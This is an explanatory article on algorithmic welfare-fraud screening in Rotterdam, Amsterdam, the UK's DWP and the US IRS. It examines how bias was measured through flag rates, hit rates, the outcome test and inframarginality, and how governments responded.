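Another 54 inputs were based on caseworkers' opinions about things like a person's appearance, motivation or ability to persuade others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, explains that the model turned any written comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as one praising their ambition. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the comments were used in a fraud model.

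Even an empty field could act as a proxy for weak Dutch. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have a comment on their attitude. For one profile of a migrant worker, the missing comment raised the score slightly.

### How the journalists got the model

Over two years, Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries (*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city also handed over the list of inputs, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the trained model when it faced possible court action.

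Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent a web page of charts instead. The page's source code contained the real records, without names or addresses. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the records. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the journalists kept the records until publication.

The code showed how the city had built the model and included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scorers. The city said it had never run that script, though it had run similar tests. With the model file, the journalists could score any hypothetical person. The training data gave them thousands of realistic profiles to start from and showed who was missing from the data.

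The records didn't include outcomes, so the journalists didn't know which of these people had broken the rules and couldn't compare hit rates or false alarms between groups.

### Two tests of the Rotterdam model

In the first test, Lighthouse Reports scored everyone in the training data, treated the highest-scoring 10% as flagged, as the city's own code did, and calculated each group's flag rate without adjusting for other differences between the groups. This shows how much flag rates differ between real groups, but not which inputs cause the differences.

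The second test changed one attribute and held the rest fixed. To test the effect of sex, the journalists scored two copies of the data, one with everyone recorded as a man and one with everyone recorded as a woman. Any difference between a person's two scores must therefore come from the sex input.

| Attribute | Groups as they were | Same people with one attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch language requirement not met | Flagged almost 2 times as often as people who had met it | Flagged more than 1.5 times as often |
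| Parenthood | Flagged a little over 2 times as often as non-parents | With one child, flagged 1.09 times as often as the 10% average |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 above men's | Average score almost 0.02 above men's, and flagged 1.25 times as often |

The two tests together show where each disparity came from. Parents were flagged much more often than other people, but changing only whether someone was a parent made little difference. Most of the gap came from things that accompany parenthood, such as having had a long relationship. By contrast, the direct penalty for being a woman was larger than the gap between real women and men, so other differences, possibly including better Dutch among women, must have partly offset it.

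The model had many language inputs, so changing only one understates the effect of language. When the journalists switched all the measures of Dutch proficiency from strong to weak, the flag rate rose 2.22 times.

### One profile, step by step

The Pulitzer Center article follows an invented recipient called Sara. It starts with a typical man of 30, born in Rotterdam, and changes him one step at a time. A higher rank means greater suspicion, and anyone ranked above 27,000 risks an investigation.

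| Change | Places gained | Rank out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man | | 16,815 |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

No single change would have put Sara over the risk line. She is still just below it after three changes, and she crosses it when money trouble, a common reason for needing welfare, is added. She differs from the man on only eight of the 315 inputs. Another invented recipient, Yusef, goes from the same starting point to 28,746 when he speaks Arabic instead of Dutch, shares a flat in a migrant neighbourhood and has a caseworker who doubts that he will find a job.

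These ranks are estimates. The journalists didn't have the scores of all 30,000 recipients, so they generated a list of scores from a bell curve, using the average and spread the city had given them. Scores are densest near the middle of such a curve, so a small rise there moves someone past thousands of people. That is partly why changing a recipient's gender to female moved them up over 4,500 places, although it raised the score by about 0.02 on average.

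The effect of each change also depends on the order of the changes, because the model's decision trees combine inputs. In the tests across the whole dataset, being a woman added 0.018 to the average score for people with children and 0.022 for people without. When the journalists combined both profiles into one of a migrant mother, the model flagged her more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

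### When attributes move together

Changing one attribute at a time can produce unrealistic profiles. Lighthouse Reports identified more than 130 fixed links between inputs and preserved them, so that no profile described a parent with no children. But many links are only tendencies. If a test changes a profile from male to female and keeps the same work history, health record and past relationships, the new profile may be rare among women, and the model's score for it is weak evidence of how it scored the women it actually ranked. The journalists acknowledge that some of their profiles were unusual in this way, such as people over 60 with a young child.

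The test measures whether the model would treat a person differently if one entry in their file changed, not how often a group faces investigation. In a second, artificial dataset that the journalists built to resemble the first, the model flagged men slightly more often than women overall, yet women still scored higher than men whose files were otherwise identical. An equal treatment lawyer might care more about the effect of sex on scores, and a city councillor about the overall rates.

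The test also misses proxies. If a model has no input for sex, changing a person's sex cannot alter the score, so the model passes even if other inputs act as proxies for it. Rotterdam's decision to remove sex but keep the mother's age at first birth would have produced that result. Ethnicity was never an input, so the journalists changed language instead, and their figures measure the effect of language rather than ethnicity on the score.

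The audit shows that the model treated otherwise identical people differently because of their sex or their proficiency in Dutch. Neither test can show how much of each gap in flag rates reflected real differences in how often groups broke the rules, because Rotterdam would not release the outcomes it held.

In an early experiment, the city's project team trained a model using only birth year, sex and country of birth, and it predicted violations no better than chance. The experiment used only about 8,000 cases from 2015, so it does not rule out small differences, but it does not support the idea that sex or origin strongly predicted a violation.

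### Rotterdam's reply

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had changed which inputs it used four times but could not remove the bias. It also agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. In 2021, by contrast, Moti had insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

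City officials defended the model's aim, saying that finding an error early spares a recipient a larger debt later. This is true for people who have an error in their file, but for everyone else an investigation is only a burden.

The city suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their results, though some later accounts credit them with stopping it. The court of audit had published its criticism in April 2021. Days later, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the city council, calling for a halt to all such profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful.

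Rotterdam then chose people for investigation at random while it developed a replacement. It planned to train the new model only on randomly selected people, so that old tips and theme investigations could not shape the scores. This addresses the selective labels problem but does not change what the labels record, so honest mistakes may still count as violations.

### Amsterdam's fairness measure

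Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers screen every new application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the screening, so that fewer people were investigated and a larger share of investigations found real errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

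Smart Check avoided several of Rotterdam's design choices. It used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects a score. The training data, about 3,400 past investigations, still had a weakness. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement.

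Amsterdam also had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the city's first model that show why this was difficult.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants who got a false alarm | 13.7% | 17.7% |
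| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who got a false alarm | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were false alarms | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, which showed that flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

Amsterdam chose the second measure and tried to equalise the share of each whole group that got a false alarm. It reasoned that needless investigations do serious harm, which all groups should bear equally. It rejected the last measure as mainly about efficiency.

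By these figures, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. Suppose the model gave a false alarm to exactly 10% of each group. A blameless Dutch applicant would then have a 19% chance of a false alarm (10 / 53), and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 25% chance (10 / 40). As long as the groups differ in this way, no model that makes any false alarms can equalize both the share of all applicants who get one and the share of blameless applicants who do.

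### Reweighting the training data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Its experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

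The city measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which few agencies do before automating a task. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, raising more false alarms about women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data held 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 brings both totals to 50. The remaining 60 Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so those totals are also 50. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an applicant was worth investigating, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that stand in for nationality.

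On the old applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost equal shares of false alarms, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction also substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew substantially too.

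### The live pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

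The model was trained on data in which half the cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants and it flagged too many of them. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may be part of the explanation. If half the applicants were men and half were women, and 10% of the men got a false alarm, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 false alarms for women and 80 for men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The real numbers may differ, but the three-month pilot was small for measuring bias in several groups at once.

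Accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving no caseworker results from the pilot to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person also reviewed each application. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model was compared with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

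Outsiders had to trust the city for these figures. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals broadly matched the city's internal reports, which were unflattering.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias" would have been hard to justify. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year of testing, though he accepted that the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

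### Whether such a model should run at all

Some critics had opposed Smart Check whatever its results. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check screened for all kinds of errors, not only fraud, so the fraud rate alone doesn't show that it was disproportionate. But errors that are not fraud are a weaker reason to score every applicant.

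Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that nobody can test for every bias. A model with no bias by nationality may still be biased against migrant women, or only against those in certain districts. The results for parents support his point. He also questioned whether a government may judge people by what others with similar records did. That objection applies even to an accurate model, so better data would not resolve it. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it.

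Other critics would allow profiling within limits. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives an independent committee's advice on the inputs to Rotterdam's model. The committee accepted age, missed appointments and type of household, and rejected sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children and caseworkers' views of a person's assertiveness. Its approval of age applies to Rotterdam only in principle, because the model's training data included just 52 people under 27. The committee considered models like Rotterdam's too complex to explain to the people they select. It would permit more if investigations served mainly to help people correct their claims, because being selected would then do less harm.

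The best argument for continuing the Smart Check pilot was that human checks had problems too. Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, recalled that until 2007 officials had visited every applicant at home. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but she did not see that as a reason to automate it. Amsterdam has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare decisions.

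## The UK model that checks Universal Credit advances

Amsterdam ended its welfare model after a pilot produced biased results. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found uneven results in a fraud model, but kept using it. The model screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with low incomes or no work. An advance is a loan to cover bills until the first payment arrives, and it can't exceed that payment's estimated amount. In the year to March 2025 the DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth about £800 million.

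Rotterdam never released the outcomes of its investigations, but the DWP has published how often the model flagged each of several groups and how often caseworkers agreed with the flags. These figures are enough to apply the outcome test, which compares hit rates between groups.

### From a request to a decision

Claimants once had to attend a meeting in person before they could get an advance. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that in the first 18 months after the DWP opened online applications, there were about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The DWP responded with new controls, including the model.

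*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how the model works. The DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests and has used it since May 2022. For each new request, the model estimates the probability of fraud from the data in the claim. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the DWP pauses the payment while a caseworker reviews the request and approves or refuses it. The DWP then adds the result to the data for later versions of the model.

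The model uses age as an input because age can affect the size of an advance. Age is the only input that is a protected characteristic. British equality law restricts discrimination based on these characteristics, which also include race, sex and disability.

The DWP's main safeguard is that a person makes every decision. Caseworkers do not see the score and do not know whether the model selected a request. The DWP also adds some randomly chosen requests that the model rated low risk to their queue. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record from December 2025, adds that claimants can appeal against a refusal or ask again, and that a refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim.

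Hiding the score makes caseworkers less likely to defer to the computer, a habit known as automation bias. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* criticised an earlier DWP assessment for not discussing this risk. The random requests also help to counter automation bias, and they reduce the selective labels problem because the DWP learns something about requests that the model would have let through. How much they help depends on their number, which the DWP has not disclosed.

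Human review can stop the DWP from wrongly refusing an advance, but the review itself burdens claimants. The National Audit Office points out that people whose requests are flagged must find and supply extra evidence. The DWP says the median delay for flagged requests that caseworkers approved was one day. That is short, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes honest claimants whom caseworkers wrongly refused.

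### The July 2025 figures

The DWP published these figures only after outside pressure. It had analysed the model's fairness in February 2024 and found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to Computer Weekly, the version of the analysis released to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, was so heavily redacted that readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse. In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked the DWP to share its results. The DWP briefed the committee in private that June and published a new assessment in July.

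The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), as the assessment is titled, covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It uses two measures:

- "Risking disparity" compares flag rates, the share of scored requests that the model marked as high risk.
- "Outcome disparity" compares hit rates, the share of flagged requests that a caseworker then refused.

The DWP reports each rate only as a ratio to a comparison group's rate, so a flag ratio of 2 means the model flagged a group twice as often as the comparison group.

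| Group | Compared with | Flag rate ratio | Hit rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
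| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in the hit rate for non-UK nationals. The DWP also calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

The ratio of 49 for people aged 66 and over is less alarming than it looks, because this group made up only 0.1% of the data. Most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit, and those who can are in unusual situations, such as having a younger partner.

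That ratio sets upper limits on flag rates that the DWP has not published. No group's flag rate can exceed 100%, so the rate for people aged 35 to 44 was at most about 2% (100 / 49.24). The rate for people aged 55 to 65 was therefore below 6%. The model flagged a small minority of every large age group, and the disparities are in who made up that minority.

### Equal hit rates and unequal burdens

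The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in 1957 to detect discrimination without knowing everything the decision-maker knew. Under this test, if a fraud-checking system applies the same standard of suspicion to everyone, its flags should be right about equally often in every group. If its flags on one group are wrong more often, it has probably been flagging that group on weaker evidence.

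By this test, nationality looks unproblematic. The hit rate for non-UK nationals was 0.97 times the rate for UK nationals, a difference small enough to be chance. But equal hit rates do not mean that honest people in both groups face the same risk of a check. Suppose the model flags 2% of requests from UK nationals and 30% of those flags are correct. The DWP's ratios then give these figures:

| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
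|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags | 200 | 454 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 29.1% |
| Flags a caseworker confirms | 60 | 132 |
| False alarms | 140 | 322 |

Non-UK nationals get 2.3 times as many false alarms as UK nationals from the same number of requests. Nearly all requests are honest, so an honest non-UK claimant is also about 2.3 times as likely to get a false alarm. The assumed hit rate hardly changes this ratio, which would be 2.28 at a hit rate of 10% and 2.37 at 60%.

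The outcome test measures the quality of flags, not their number. Amsterdam tried to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, and by that measure foreign claimants fare much worse under the DWP's model. The outcome test is closer to the measure Amsterdam rejected, the share of flags that were wrong.

The DWP argues that some disparities are expected, because fraud is unevenly spread and fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. If criminals often invent foreign identities, for instance, requests that appear to come from foreign nationals will include more fraud, and the model will flag more of them. The figures fit this explanation, since caseworkers confirmed about 2.2 times as many frauds per request from non-UK nationals (2.27 × 0.97). That would make the disparity a form of risk targeting, but honest foreign claimants would still be flagged more often because of other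 people's fraud.

### When hit rates mislead

The outcome test can also indicate discrimination where there is none. Suppose a system flags every request with at least a 20% chance of fraud, whoever makes it. It flags 100 requests from each of two groups, some barely over the threshold and some far above it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests with a 20% chance of fraud | 50 | 90 |
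| Flagged requests with an 80% chance of fraud | 50 | 10 |
| Expected frauds among the 100 flags | 50 | 26 |

Both groups faced the same threshold, but group A had more blatant cases, so the hit rate is 50% in group A and 26% in group B. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the system flagged group B on weaker grounds.

Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a system applies a double standard depends on the marginal cases, which only just qualify for a flag, but the hit rate averages over all flagged cases, including those far past the margin. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can produce misleading results in practice.

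Inframarginality could explain some of the DWP's results. The hit rate for people aged 55 to 65 was 0.58 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. The model may have flagged both groups at the same level of risk, while the younger group included more cases of obvious fraud. The hit rates alone don't show whether this happened.

### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel (2024) show in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that comparing how often a system flags each group, as well as how often those flags are correct, can often reveal a double standard. Their robust outcome test finds a double standard against a group only if the system flags that group more often and those flags are correct less often.

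The proof begins with the supposition that the model held older claimants to the same standard as younger ones, or to a stricter one. If older claimants pose less risk, the model would then flag them no more often than younger ones. If they pose more risk, its flags on them would be right at least as often. A group with both a higher flag rate and a lower hit rate must therefore have faced a looser standard.

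Let r be the chance that a request is fraudulent, given the information available when the decision is made. The proof assumes that, as r increases, the share of requests that come from the group in question either only rises or only falls. The group with more risk overall then also has more risk among the requests above any given threshold. The assumption can fail if fraud is much easier to recognise in one group than in the other.

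Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption against data on loans, law students' bar exams, reoffending and police searches, and found that it approximately held in all four. In simulations based on these data, the robust test was almost always right when it was conclusive, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the system favoured.

They then applied the robust test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California. It indicated that 33 agencies searched Black people on weaker grounds than white people. The ordinary test suggested the opposite in about a third of agencies, a result that contradicts most other research on police searches.

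The next table shows the results of both tests on the DWP's figures alongside the department's own reading. The DWP considers a result good if the two rates are "consistent", which in practice means that both are higher or both are lower than in the comparison group.

| Group | DWP's reading | Ordinary outcome test | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Good | Flagged on stronger grounds | Inconclusive |
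| Aged 25 to 34 | Good | Flagged on stronger grounds | Inconclusive |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Inconsistent | Flagged on weaker grounds | Flagged on weaker grounds |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Inconsistent | Flagged on weaker grounds | Flagged on weaker grounds |
| Aged 66 and over | Inconsistent | Flagged on weaker grounds | Flagged on weaker grounds, but a very small group |
| Non-UK nationals | Inconsistent | No clear difference | Inconclusive |
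| Couples | Good | Flagged on weaker grounds | Inconclusive |
| Reported an illness | Good | Flagged on weaker grounds | Inconclusive |

The finding against the model is strongest for people aged 55 to 65, because both gaps are large. The National Audit Office reports that the model applies a single threshold, so the looser standard must come from the scores, which apparently overstate the risk that older claimants are committing fraud. The test could be wrong here if the model identified fraud by younger people with near certainty but was poor at distinguishing honest older claimants from dishonest ones. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because the DWP has not published how the scores are distributed.

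The evidence of a double standard for non-UK nationals is weaker than some accounts suggest. The National Audit Office describes them, like older claimants, as "over-referred". Their hit rate was slightly lower, but the gap could be due to chance, so the robust test is inconclusive. There is still some reason for suspicion, because if requests from foreign nationals really are riskier, a single standard would usually make flags on them correct more often, and they were not.

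The DWP's own test resembles the robust test, since both look for a group that is flagged more often than another but whose flags are correct less often. When one group is higher on both measures, Gaebler and Goel regard the result as inconclusive, while the DWP regards it as a sign that the model is working. This matters a lot for couples, who were flagged slightly less often than single people and whose flags were correct only about a quarter as often. If 30% of flags on single people are correct, only about 7% of flags on couples are, and couples get about 10% more false alarms per request despite being flagged less.

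A single standard could produce that result only if the model flags requests with a chance of fraud as low as 7%. The DWP could easily check whether it does, but instead classed the result as good because both ratios were below 1.

The DWP also treats consistent hit rates as a sign that the model flags each group in proportion to its level of fraud, but a hit rate describes only flagged requests. Measuring fraud in a whole group requires random checks. The DWP already makes some, so it could estimate fraud in each group if its samples are large enough, but it has not published such estimates.

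### What counts as a correct flag

All these tests assume that the hit rates are accurate. The DWP counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refuses the advance. When police search a car, they either find contraband or they don't, but a refusal is an official's judgment. It may sometimes show only that a claimant could not produce documents quickly or explain their situation clearly.

Gaebler and Goel warn that their test requires unbiased outcomes. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts the test to study academic peer review, similarly notes that the theorem concerns the outcome the decision-maker cares about, while researchers often have only a stand-in for it.

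Errors by caseworkers could easily hide a disparity. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse some honest foreign claimants who lack British paperwork. Each wrongful refusal counts as a successful flag, which raises the hit rate for foreign nationals and makes the model look fairer than it is. The refusals also enter the training data, so later versions could give similar claimants higher scores. The DWP could measure these errors by having a second caseworker re-examine a sample of refusals with more time and evidence.

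The assessment also covers only age, one of the nine characteristics protected by British law. The DWP asks claimants about others in an optional questionnaire, but it will not analyse a trait unless at least 70% of people answered, and too few of the people flagged had done so. The rule is statistically sensible, since people who answer may differ from those who don't, but because of it nobody knows whether the model treats people differently by race, sex or disability.

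The DWP says that nationality is not a protected characteristic and that its nationality figures cannot be used as a proxy for one. But the Equality Act defines race to include nationality, so the DWP may have measured part of a protected characteristic without recognising it as one.

### The claim that the model is three times better than chance

The DWP's main evidence that the model works is that its flags are 2.9 times as likely to be right as checks on a random sample. The DWP says this sample combines randomly selected low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions".

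If this means that half the sample came from each category, the figure is impossible without a further adjustment. Suppose 30% of high-risk requests are fraudulent and no low-risk ones are. The sample would then contain 15% fraud, and the fraud rate among the requests the model flagged as high-risk would be exactly twice the rate in the sample. Any fraud among the low-risk requests would bring the ratio below 2.

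The DWP may have weighted the sample to match the real mix of requests. Or it may have meant that it took the same fraction of each category, such as one request in every hundred, which would make the sample representative. Either method would be sound. The later transparency record calls the group a "stratified random sample" but does not explain how the DWP weighted it.

Even if the figure is right, the model could still miss most fraud. The share of all fraud that a model catches equals the share of requests it flags multiplied by how many times better than chance its flags are. The age ratios imply that the model flagged less than 4% of all requests, so it caught at most about 12% (4% × 2.9) of the fraudulent requests it scored. Other checks may have caught some of the rest.

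Trendall reports that Sir Peter Schofield, the DWP's most senior official, told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. In that time caseworkers refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. Schofield wrote that the department's wider improvements had prevented much more fraud. The DWP estimates that losses on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but these ranges overlap so much that the size of the fall is uncertain.

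### DWP's conclusion and its critics

The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. It cited human review, the short delays and the model's performance. It also admitted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

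The DWP's case is partly persuasive, because without targeting it might have to demand evidence from everyone, which would burden far more honest people. It also published results that embarrassed it, and it makes random checks that many agencies do not. But it had no measurements for most protected characteristics, so its conclusion about discrimination relies heavily on the safeguards.

In comments to Trendall, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the model was proportionate, given the small savings. The DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost, and the National Audit Office found that the department had no separate estimate of that cost. Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse. This criticism is fair for race and sex but too strong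 for age, which the DWP did test.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. The group says the model profiled about a million people in a year. A halt would be a drastic response to a small unexplained difference, but the gap for people aged 55 to 65 is not small.

The dispute is hard to resolve from outside because the DWP keeps so much secret. Its transparency record withholds 17 fields, including how often it uses the model and what the training data was, because the DWP says fraudsters could exploit them. That concern is reasonable for the list of inputs, but flag rates by age group seem unlikely to help a fraudster. Lighthouse Reports scored altered profiles in Rotterdam, but outsiders cannot do that here without access to the DWP's model.

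The IMA, a public body that protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, saw confidential material when it investigated whether the model discriminated by nationality. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the evidence, including some from a site visit, showed that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA closed the case in August 2026 without further action.

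This makes it less likely that the model penalises foreign nationals directly. But the model flagged them 2.27 times as often without using nationality, so its other inputs must be related to nationality. Those inputs may indicate real fraud, or they may act as proxies, as the language inputs did in Rotterdam. The IMA's published summary does not discuss the 2.27 figure, and the classified evidence behind its decision is not open to challenge.

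### A second model on trial

The 2024–25 figures are for the model before the promised retraining. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the changes would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. The department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

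The following month an MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. In its answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP gave none of these figures and said it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, because the advances model sends requests to a caseworker rather than a fraud investigator, but the DWP had already published age ratios that would have partly answered the question.

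Four weeks later, on 19 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, this time to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. The DWP said that staff would make all decisions, but researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. The National Audit Office had earlier listed four models in development, including one to help detect and correct errors in existing claims.

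The reviews, known as Targeted Case Reviews, are a much larger programme than the checks on advances. Staff reviewed 1.15 million claims between August 2022 and March 2025. Until now the DWP has selected claims with simple rules or at random. Big Brother Watch complains that the department will not explain how or why it flags people for these reviews. The group says internal tests of other pilot models also found disparities by traits such as age and nationality.

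A false alarm in this programme does more harm than a one-day wait for an advance. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence and then answer questions by telephone, and the DWP can suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands put him under serious "psychological strain". For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

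The existing rules also show how hit rates can mislead when the definition of a hit changes. In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample that the DWP uses for its national statistics, so on these figures targeting was worse than chance. But the DWP told the National Audit Office that the two rates are not really comparable, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. The DWP could make a fair comparison by applying the same definition to the claims it already selects for review at random, and could then publish the results by age and nationality alongside those for the new model.

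## US tax audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit

Like Universal Credit, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the income of people in low-paid work, but Americans claim it on their tax returns and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks the claims. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race or use it to decide whom to audit, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

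The researchers analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. They also had the results of nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show how much tax people underreport, whether or not anyone suspected them. Outsiders never got this kind of data from Rotterdam or the DWP.

### The credit and the audits

The EITC is refundable, so the government pays out any part of the credit that exceeds the tax a person owes. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014 and received $2,122 on average. The maximum was $496 for a claimant without children and $6,143 for one with three or more, so the amount depends heavily on whether a claimant may count a child. The child must be a specified kind of relative and live with the claimant for more than half the year. In fiscal year 2025, 22.2 million refunds included the credit, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS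 Provides Year in Review in 2025 Data Book*.

About a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and many observers blame the complicated rules. Heavy auditing of the EITC goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding by promising Republicans in Congress more enforcement. In recent years, 40% or more of audits of individuals have examined returns claiming the EITC.

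The IRS conducts 94% of these audits by post. It asks the claimant for documents about one or a few items on the return, and if no adequate reply arrives in time, it generally disallows the claim. A claimant who misses or doesn't understand the letter can therefore lose the credit without anyone establishing that the claim was wrong. In about two thirds of cases, the IRS withholds the refund until the audit ends.

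An automated program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. It checks returns against custody, birth and prison records, applies a set of rules and calculates risk scores. No examiner reviews its selections. The government says that neither race nor place of residence affects selection.

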